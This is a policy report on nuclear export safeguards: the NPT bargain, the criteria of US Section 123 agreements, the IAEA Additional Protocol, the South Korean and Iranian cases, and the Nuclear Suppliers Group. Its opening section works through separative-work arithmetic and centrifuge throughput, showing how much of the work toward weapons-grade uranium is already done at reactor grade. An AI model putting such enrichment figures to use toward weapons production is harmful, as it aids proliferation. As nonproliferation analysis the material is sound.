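# Safeguards Preconditions for Civil Nuclear Cooperation, and What They Suggest for Sharing Advanced AI

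## Background: why nuclear exports carry conditions

Most suppliers will sell a state a nuclear power reactor, or the fuel to run one, only if it accepts conditions. The buyer must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes, count and measure its nuclear material. It must promise not to make explosives from what it buys, and to ask the supplier before reselling the goods or treating the fuel in certain ways. Some suppliers have at times also asked for wider inspection rights, or a promise never to build plants that can make bomb material. All of these are safeguards preconditions. "Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for its accounting, monitoring and inspection.

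The conditions come mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and from the suppliers' own laws, above all Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States has concluded more than 20 bilateral agreements under that section, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer from the US Congressional Research Service (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

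### One technology for fuel and for bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element whose nuclei differ in weight. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can keep a chain reaction going by itself. Most power reactors need uranium with about 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

The physicist Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, explains how a plant raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant separates them using their very small difference in mass. It turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and spins it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall. The gas near the axis, now slightly richer in uranium-235, goes forward to the next machine,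 and the poorer gas goes back to the previous one. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants chain hundreds or thousands of them together.

The machines that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for other uses, since an operator can feed 5% uranium back in and enrich it further. The level a country stops at is an imperfect sign of its purpose. Electricity programmes seldom need more than a few percent, but according to *The Devil's Work*, an article for the American Physical Society, many research and medical-isotope reactors run on uranium near 20%, and some naval reactors use far higher grades.

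Plutonium is another route to a weapon. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Plutonium-239 is about as useful for fission as uranium-235, and part of it remains in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves that fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. Holdren judges reprocessing to be more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

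According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), a programme with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plants generally poses little proliferation risk. This is why suppliers compete to sell reactors, which are huge and expensive, but argue for years over whether the buyer may own centrifuges.

### How much of the work is already done at 5%

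Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), a quantity that depends on the masses and grades of uranium going in and coming out and on nothing else about the plant. The theory goes back to Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who wrote it up around 1941 for the British bomb effort and never published it. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, follows the paper to Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, whose own article became the standard account. (Fuchs was by then spying for the Soviet Union.)

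The calculation gives each batch of uranium a "value" per kilogram, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is calculated by multiplying the mass of each material by its value, V, then adding the results for the product and the depleted leftovers, called tails, and subtracting the result for the feed. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure end, so separative work includes stripping the tails as well as enriching the product.

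Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), with tails at 0.3%, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of feed, because uranium-235 is conserved. This leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed. Multiplying these by the masses gives separative work of 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units (SWU).

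Producing 1 kg of reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 5%, takes about 7.2 separative work units (SWU). The number of such kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 90% depends on how much of their uranium-235 the operator extracts in the later step, so there are two defensible estimates of the share of the total work already done at reactor grade.

| Starting stock | Leftovers of the later step | Stock needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of 193 SWU |
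|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 5% | 0.711% (natural grade) | 20.8 kg | 150 SWU | 78% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 4.55 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 20% | 0.711% (natural grade) | 4.63 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |

The total stays at 193 in every row because leftover material of natural grade can be reused as fresh feed at the start. Holdren, who assumes 0.3% tails throughout and a 93% product, also gets 71% for a 5% stock.

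Most of the sorting needed to make weapons-grade uranium happens at low enrichment levels, where it looks like civilian fuel production. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5% uranium-235, a plant must remove some 860 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90%, it must remove only about 130 more.

By Holdren's figures, a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 20,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5% each year. Producing that takes 146,000 separative work units (SWU), which about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges can deliver. The same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design, or nearly 30 of a more efficient one, while drawing only around two megawatts of electricity. Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the American strikes of June 2025, according to leaked IAEA figures. Holdren estimates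 that producing that stock had taken 55,000 SWU. Enriching it to 93% would have taken about 1,500 more.

So a limit on the enrichment level, the obvious condition for a supplier to ask for, delays the production of weapons-grade uranium by less than the percentages suggest. A supplier who wants a longer delay must also limit the stockpile and the number of centrifuges, or persuade the buyer not to have an enrichment plant.

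### The NPT bargain and the quarrel over Article IV

Under the NPT, states give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In Articles I and II, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass on weapons or help others make them, and every other party promises not to make or acquire any. To check compliance, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also bars every party from supplying such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards apply to the material concerned. In 1974 the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, specified which items this export rule covers in what VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*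 describes as "trigger lists", because selling a listed item triggers the safeguards requirement.

In return, the first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties equally to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in keeping with Articles I and II. The second paragraph commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

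Whether this right covers enrichment and reprocessing has been in dispute for decades. The article mentions neither, and the negotiations indicate that this was not an oversight. Some states asked for explicit recognition of a right to the whole fuel cycle, as the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* recounts, but the final text does not contain it. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the phrase "peaceful purpose", argues that the drafters were well aware of both technologies and left them out on purpose, since naming them would have given every state legal authority to develop the entire cycle.

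The United States has long held that Article IV of the NPT includes no right to enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) links this position to Washington's wider effort to keep the technology from spreading. Ford (2009), in *Obama’s chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, defends a narrow reading based on the article's wording, arguing that a right to nuclear energy does not entitle a government to whatever technology it wants. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, agree. In a covering note, Sokolski asks whether Washington's opposition to enrichment in Iran was a one-off, given signs that the United States might help Saudi Arabia enrich.

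Iran reads the article as covering every step of fuel production. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, finds that Iran's reading is perhaps not legally wrong, because the text is ambiguous and neither recognises a right to enrich nor forbids enrichment. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) took much the same view of the text, and added that the working rules had grown out of negotiation and custom.

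A different argument accepts that the right may include enrichment but says a state can lose it. The right holds only "in conformity with" Articles I and II, so a state that does weapons work forfeits it. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, takes this position, which makes Iran's right depend on whether it has done military work. This argument is easier to support from the text, but it gives a supplier no case against enrichment by a buyer with a clean record.

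Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment, so it neither lists enrichment as an entitlement nor bans it. States are free to do what they have not promised to avoid, and Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, all non-nuclear-weapon parties, enrich uranium under IAEA inspection. Suppliers can set terms without settling whether there is a right to enrich, because Article IV calls for exchange in general, and no government has successfully used it to force a particular seller to hand over a centrifuge plant. The greater difficulty is political. Pandey points to the ordinary meaning of "inalienable", which describes something its holder can neither lose nor give away, and a government that promises not to enrich has to explain at home why it gave up what its neighbours keep. Lawyers can answer that it has merely agreed not to use whatever right it has, but that seldom settles a domestic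 debate.

### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers

A non-nuclear-weapon state meets its Article III duty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a standard model from the early 1970s. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, keeps accounts of every movement, and lets inspectors compare those accounts with the material itself. The agreement covers all nuclear material, imported or domestically produced, in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Under the model's wording, quoted by Kerr and Nikitin, safeguards serve "the exclusive purpose" of verifying that material has not gone into nuclear explosives.

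In practice, inspectors can check only what the state declares. Routine inspections take place where nuclear material is present, so they don't cover workshops that build centrifuges, laboratories that test rotors without uranium, or mines, whose ore the IAEA does not count as nuclear material for this purpose. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists all of these as gaps in its analysis of the US-Saudi agreement. Comprehensive safeguards are thus good at catching a state that takes material out of a declared plant, but weak at catching one that secretly builds a second plant. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement based on a 1997 model, is meant to narrow that gap.

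States with very little nuclear material may have a "small quantities protocol," which suspends most of the inspection procedures in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Saudi Arabia's agreement dates from 2009, but the country had such a protocol until 2024.

### Section 123 and its nine criteria

American law goes further than the NPT's export rule. The treaty obliges a supplier to see that safeguards cover what it sells. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 the United States has also required a non-nuclear-weapon buyer to keep safeguards on everything else it has. That is one of nine criteria in Section 123, which sits in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*. Congress wrote six of the nine in 1978 (numbers 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 below) and carried over the other three, reworded, from the older law. In plain words, a partner must accept that:

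1. safeguards stay on everything the United States supplies, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner has it, even if the agreement lapses;
2. a non-nuclear-weapon state keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, whatever its origin;
3. none of the supplied goods, nor material made with them, will serve nuclear explosives, research on them or any other military purpose;
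4. the United States may demand its goods back, with the material made from them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement;
5. nothing goes on to a third country or an unauthorised person without American consent;
6. the partner guards the material adequately against theft;
7. the partner will not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval;
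8. plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium above 20% stay only in stores that the United States has approved in advance;
9. the same terms bind any plant or material that the partner produces with sensitive technology from the United States.

The United States makes some exceptions for military cooperation and for the recognised nuclear-weapon states. An agreement that meets the criteria sets the terms for trade but does not commit either side to a sale. Each shipment of reactors or fuel needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate provision of the Act requires the government to stop exports if a non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a device or materially breaks its safeguards agreement. The President may waive the cut-off on national security grounds, subject to review by Congress.

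### Consent rights, and Japan's advance consent

Criterion 7 gives the United States what negotiators call a consent right. The criterion covers material used in a supplied facility as well as supplied material, so a partner that buys fuel in Europe and burns it in an American-supplied reactor needs U.S. permission to reprocess the spent fuel.

The United States grants permission through a "subsequent arrangement". The Secretary of Energy publishes a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, and it can take effect no sooner than 15 days later. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also report the reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers and wait 15 days of congressional session. If the plant had not processed power reactor fuel before March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must also judge that the arrangement will not significantly raise the risk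 of proliferation. Their main consideration is whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the state could turn the material into a bomb.

Japan was the first to use the procedure. In August 1978 it asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and for the next ten years it sought consent for each arrangement separately. Under the revised US-Japan agreement, in force since July 1988, an implementing agreement gave 30 years' advance consent for shipments of spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. In October 1988 a further 30-year consent took effect for returning the separated plutonium to Japan by sea. The Arms Control Association describes the arrangement more broadly, as advance consent to Japanese reprocessing for the civil power programme. Kerr and Nikitin note that the terms were controversial but that Congress did not block the agreement.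 The agreement's first term ended in July 2018, and it now runs until one side ends it.

Buyers badly want advance consent because no utility will plan a fuel cycle around a permit that a new administration may refuse. A supplier that grants it gives up, for a generation, the case-by-case veto that provided most of the consent right's value.

### How Congress can object

The State Department negotiates a 123 agreement with technical help from the Energy Department, which must concur. The Secretary of State then prepares an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement and a classified annex. In the statement, the Secretary assesses whether the agreement meets each of the nine criteria and whether its controls are adequate. The President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it.

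The text then goes to Congress for 90 days of "continuous session". The first 30 are for consultation with the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees, and the next 60 are for review by Congress as a whole, during which both committees hold hearings. Weekends count, but days on which either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution do not. If a Congress ends its final session before the 90 days are up, the count restarts from zero in the next Congress. When the Obama administration submitted a renewed agreement with Norway in June 2016, so few days remained that Congress passed a special law in December to approve it. The count for the US-Saudi agreement began after the Trump administration submitted it on 24 August 2026.

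A "non-exempt" agreement, which meets all nine criteria, may enter into force at the end of the congressional review period unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. The President may exempt an agreement from any criterion that the President judges would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. An exempt agreement can enter into force only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. Every 123 agreement in force counts as non-exempt, including the one with India, for which Congress passed a separate law in 2006 that waived some of the requirements.

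The ordinary route heavily favours the President, more than Congress first intended. Under the 1978 rules, the two chambers could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions that way, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Opponents of an agreement that the President supports therefore usually need two thirds of both chambers to block it.

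Congress has had more success attaching conditions to nuclear agreements than blocking them. It let the first agreement with China go ahead in 1985 but barred export licences until the President certified that China would use the goods peacefully and submitted a report on China's non-proliferation policy. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress also suspended nuclear cooperation. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March, more than twelve years after Congress had approved the agreement.

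### What the statute does not require

The nine criteria do not include an Additional Protocol, and Argentina and Brazil have 123 agreements in force without one. A December 2019 law comes closer to requiring one. It bars the President from sending Congress a proliferation assessment for a country that has not signed and implemented an Additional Protocol, and the 60-day review period cannot start without that assessment. The bar does not apply to countries that already had an agreement in effect on 19 June 2019. For any other country, it lifts 90 days after the President reports to Congress on how the agreement would serve American security and not contribute to proliferation. Congress does not vote on the report. Having to report and wait three months is some deterrent, but a small one for an administration that has already decided to go ahead.

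The Act does not ban enrichment either, and Criterion 7 applies only where American material or technology is involved. A partner that mines its own uranium and enriches it in centrifuges of its own design, without American material or technology, does not need American permission under Section 123, even if the plant alarms its neighbours. It would only have to declare the plant to the IAEA and let inspectors in. To close this gap, American negotiators need the partner to promise separately to forgo all enrichment and reprocessing, which it is free to refuse. The United Arab Emirates made that promise in its 2009 agreement, which a State Department spokesman later called the "gold standard".

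## The Additional Protocol: from the Iraq discovery to a condition of supply

A promise not to enrich uranium is worth little if nobody can look for a hidden plant, and until the 1990s the IAEA had almost no routine way to do so. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it all accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods at once. Iraq had done part of this work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Its most advanced effort used large electromagnets, a method from the American bomb programme of the Second World War that most specialists thought obsolete.

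In August 1991 the IAEA's Director General reported Iraq's non-compliance to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency. In their Brookhaven National Laboratory history, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) trace the whole overhaul of safeguards to that year's events in Iraq.

The North Korean case exposed a different weakness. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. The inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, and so possibly to more plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a "special inspection" of two sites that it thought held reprocessing waste. Comprehensive agreements allow these exceptional visits to places a country has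 not declared. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, and the IAEA had a legal right to ask for more access, but it used that right so rarely that a request amounted to an accusation. It needed a form of access to undeclared places that governments could grant routinely.

### From "93+2" to a model text

From 1992, the Board reaffirmed in several decisions that safeguards must check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the agency's staff began a review called "Programme 93+2" in December 1993. In June 1995 they divided their proposals into Part 1, measures they believed existing agreements already permitted, and Part 2, measures that needed new legal authority.

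Environmental sampling at declared plants fell into Part 1, so the IAEA could do it without any new agreement. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed microscopic particles even when operators keep them clean. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles collected. A particle of 60% enriched uranium needs explaining if the plant has no declared enrichment above 5%. The IAEA first takes a baseline sample at each plant, then compares later samples with the baseline and with the declared operations. By the end of June 1997 it had baselines for eight enrichment plants in five states and for 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states.

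Part 2 became the Additional Protocol. The Board set up a committee in June 1996, and 61 states took part in four rounds of talks. They struggled most to balance the agency's need for information and access against the states' commercial secrets and constitutional limits. The January 1997 round alone took 19 daytime and seven evening meetings. Some ideas never reached the committee, including a proposal for the IAEA to verify certain imports, which Rosenthal and colleagues say was dropped before the 1996 draft. The Board approved the model text on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540.

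A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline to sign an additional protocol, but if it signs one, it must accept every measure in the model protocol. The nuclear-weapon states and states outside the NPT may choose which measures to accept. India, which is outside the NPT, later signed a weaker version.

### What a state has to declare

Besides its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, a state with a protocol has to describe the industry and research around them. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and the state updates most of it by 15 May each year. It must include:

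- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map;
- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, wherever it takes place, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
- the location and scale of 15 kinds of manufacturing, among them centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite and hot cells;
- uranium mines and concentration plants, with their capacity and the country's yearly output;
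- stocks of uranium concentrate of more than ten tonnes at one location;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The state also reports exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm a delivery, which gives the agency two accounts of the same shipment.

The item on research covers the rotor-testing laboratories that comprehensive safeguards miss. But a government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the work of private laboratories, and only when that work relates to enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes. In 1996 and 1997, several delegations worried about what their constitutions allowed them to demand of private firms and citizens.

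The definition of research is also limited to the fuel cycle, from uranium conversion to the processing of high-level waste. It leaves out basic science, medical isotopes and work on the weapon itself, so a team that tests explosive lenses for a warhead without nuclear material has nothing to declare under the protocol.

### Complementary access

The inspectors' new right of entry is called complementary access. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich place it between routine and special inspections in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The activities they may carry out depend on the location.

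| Place | Ground for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Selective checks for undeclared material or work | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Mines, concentration plants and declared stocks outside normal accounting | The same | Also count and sample the material and examine records |
| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that the plant is out of use | As on a declared site |
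| Listed workshops and research sites without nuclear material | Only to resolve a question or an inconsistency | Look, sample, measure radiation, check production and shipping records |
| Any other location the IAEA names | Only to resolve a question or an inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look and measure if the samples do not settle the matter |

As the last two rows show, inspectors cannot roam the country freely. The IAEA may not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It must normally give the government a chance to explain a discrepancy before requesting access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the access. If the government cannot open a workshop or an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as allowing sampling at an adjacent location.

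A government can also insist on "managed access", covering equipment or restricting inspectors' routes to protect commercial secrets or information useful to would-be proliferators. The inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear activity is taking place there.

The Arms Control Association lists wide-area environmental sampling among the protocol's tools. This means collecting air, water or soil over a whole region to find an unknown nuclear facility. Under Article 9, the IAEA cannot ask for it until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures. Without that approval, inspectors can demand samples only at specific places they have already picked out, so they first need a lead from satellite images, trade records or another government's intelligence.

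### Two different conclusions

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement in force, the IAEA can conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

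Inspectors who may visit only declared places will find no undeclared work whether or not it exists, so their failure to find any is almost no evidence that a country has none. Under an Additional Protocol they can see the workshops, compare exports with imports, visit any building on a site at short notice and ask about anything that does not fit. A hidden enrichment plant would then have a fair chance of leaving a trace, so several years without one are some evidence that no such plant exists. The IAEA's conclusion is still a judgement that it has seen no indication of undeclared work, not proof that there is none.

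The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how staff decide where to look in states that already have the broader conclusion. They map the routes by which the state could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take, using a standard model of a secret plant. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. Inspectors put the most effort into short routes and routes through enrichment or reprocessing. Complementary access is their main tool in the field for detecting undeclared steps.

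A state that signs a protocol does not automatically receive the broader conclusion. For 2025, the IAEA drew it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The process can take more than a decade. The IAEA first reached the conclusion for Morocco for 2024, although Morocco's protocol had been in force since 2011. A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own, as Ukraine has, because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material. A supplier that demands a protocol therefore gets an inspection right immediately but may wait years for the assurance.

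### South Korea, 2004

South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004. That August, when its first declaration was due, the government told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of roughly 10% uranium-235 and a peak of 77%. Inspectors followed up and learned that South Korean scientists had also separated a very small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and made undeclared uranium metal.

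The quantities were thousands of times smaller than a weapon needs, and the government said the scientists had done the laser work on their own initiative. In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about the failure to report, but did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

South Korea was already obliged to declare the experiments, because they used nuclear material and so fell under the comprehensive agreement it had accepted in the 1970s. The protocol made hiding them riskier. Once a government has to describe its laboratories and knows that inspectors may arrive the next day to take swipe samples, disclosing past experiments is safer than concealing them. For a supplier, this is probably the best evidence that the protocol works. But South Korea had a large civil programme, close ties to Washington and every reason to clear its name, so its case is weaker evidence of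 how a determined proliferator would behave.

### Iran, 2003 to 2026

Iran is the harder test, having applied the protocol twice and stopped both times. The Board approved Iran's protocol in November 2003. Iran signed it the following month and began to apply it provisionally, which the model text allows before ratification, but stopped in February 2006. It applied the protocol provisionally again from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal, Iran stopped again on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025), although news reports sometimes put this halt in 2023. Iran has not resumed applying the protocol and has never ratified it.

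During the second period the protocol produced findings, but slowly. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for complementary access to two locations that Iran had not declared. Iran refused until late August, after the Board had passed a resolution calling on it to cooperate, so a procedure designed for 24 hours' notice took seven months. Samples from both places contained particles of processed uranium. Disputes over these and other undeclared locations continued for years, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over them since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

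According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has sent no updated declarations since February 2021, and the agency has had no complementary access anywhere in the country. It has also had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran owns. Some of the lost access came from the 2015 deal rather than the protocol, but Iran ended access under both on the same day. The IAEA concludes that it will be unable to give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities until Iran applies the protocol.

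The basic inspections have since largely stopped too. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. In June 2026 it reported that the Bushehr power station was the only declared facility it had been able to inspect in the preceding months.

A practical lesson of the Iranian case for suppliers is to insist on a protocol *in force*, because a state that applies one provisionally can stop when relations sour, as Iran did. The IAEA objects to Iran's halt because it went against Security Council and Board resolutions. On the same day, Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA criticizes that step in stronger language, calling early notice a legal obligation under Iran's safeguards agreement.

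The protocol is also not enough where a state has already hidden a programme. In September 2005, while Iran was still applying the protocol, the IAEA told its Board that it needed measures beyond it to resolve questions about Iran's past nuclear activities. It wanted to interview individuals and see procurement records and dual-use equipment, but the model text gives no general right to any of these.

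### From good practice to condition of supply

Australia, a large uranium exporter, brought the first protocol into force in December 1997. In 2005 it announced that it would sell uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they had one. Canada and Japan have taken a similar position with their partners. The European Union regards a comprehensive safeguards agreement plus a protocol as the current verification standard under the NPT.

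In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed that, from the following year, only states that had signed an additional protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. The G8, a group of leading industrial countries, backed the idea at its summit that summer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was the natural place to adopt it, since it had made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply in 1992. But the NSG decides by consensus, and two of its members, Brazil and Argentina, had no protocol and did not want one. The condition would have barred them from importing such equipment from other members.

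The proposal failed, and in 2011 the NSG adopted the condition only for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Even there, it allowed for the joint inspections that Brazil and Argentina run. Jonas and colleagues, two of whom worked on these questions for the US government, count seven years of internal debate before that narrower agreement. The NSG's guidelines are also not binding.

The United States has therefore relied on negotiation. According to the Arms Control Association, few 123 agreements lack the protocol, and both parties have long supported requiring it. The agreements with Argentina and Brazil, which lack it, date from shortly after the model text appeared. In December 2019 Congress gave the practice some legal force with the reporting duty in the defence authorisation act for 2020.

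The Trump administration sent such a report on Saudi Arabia in November 2025, and the two governments signed their agreement the following July, long after the 90-day wait had ended. The law required the administration to state its reasons in writing, but Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that by then it had already decided to rely on a bilateral safeguards arrangement instead of the Additional Protocol.

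### Who stays out, and why

Additional Protocols are probably now in force in 146 states. The IAEA counted 144 on 30 June 2025, when 47 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force. The European Union said in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had brought protocols into force that year, and the IAEA dates Somalia's safeguards agreement to 10 April. The Arms Control Association's September 2026 count is still 144 states, plus Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

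Many of the states without an Additional Protocol in force have hardly any nuclear material. The smaller group that matters to suppliers includes Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

States most readily object that the protocol is voluntary, and legally they are right. The NPT requires safeguards but does not mention the protocol, which came almost thirty years later. Jonas and colleagues reply that parties to the treaty must accept whatever procedures are needed to establish that all their material is under safeguards, and that the IAEA cannot establish this without the protocol. Most governments would not go that far, since it would turn an optional instrument into a duty that nobody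 signed up to. A supplier can require the protocol without this argument, because it may refuse to sell for its own reasons and the buyer may look elsewhere. The objection has more force when all the major suppliers set the condition together, because the buyer then has nowhere else to look and a voluntary protocol becomes a requirement for any nuclear trade.

Brazil's main complaint is that the protocol is discriminatory, because it puts more intrusive inspections on states that renounced nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm as Article VI of the NPT requires. Washington anticipated this objection in the 1990s. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis of the American protocol, attributes the strength of the model text to the United States' voluntary acceptance of its measures, and describes the US signature as a significant factor in many other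 states' early decisions to sign. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states now have some version of the protocol in force.

That only partly answers the complaint about unequal burdens. Each of the five chose which measures to accept, and because they possess weapons legally, inspectors there have no hidden bomb programme to look for. It does not address the complaint about disarmament or Egypt's long-standing refusal to accept more inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT, and better inspection terms cannot settle either dispute.

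The complaints about cost and commercial secrecy are easier to test. Brazil has argued that the protocol would bring needless expense and stifle its industry with new regulation. The model text commits the IAEA to keep its activities to the minimum consistent with their purpose, and states as small as Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have taken it on. The IAEA also reports that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost every state where it applied its latest method of planning inspections. All of those states already had the broader conclusion, so the finding does not show what a newcomer with a large programme would face in its first years.

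Such a country has more to declare and protect. In 2004 Brazil screened its centrifuges at Resende from inspectors to guard their design. Managed access is meant to address such concerns. The remaining burden is mostly paperwork for companies that make rotor tubes or graphite, and few countries have many such companies.

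## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: the India exception of 2008 and the enrichment criteria of 2011

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members would not make the Additional Protocol a general condition of supply, was formed after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water supplied by the United States, and India had received both under peaceful-use agreements. McGoldrick (2011), in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, calls the test perhaps the most important factor in the NSG's creation. India had never joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty. The main exporters began to meet in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978.

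### How the group decides

The guidelines go further than the NPT's own export rule, which covers nuclear material and specially designed equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) points out that the treaty rule omits technology, such as reactor designs, and dual-use equipment, which has both industrial and nuclear uses. Part 1 of the guidelines covers nuclear goods and the know-how behind them. Members added Part 2, on dual-use goods, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb programme.

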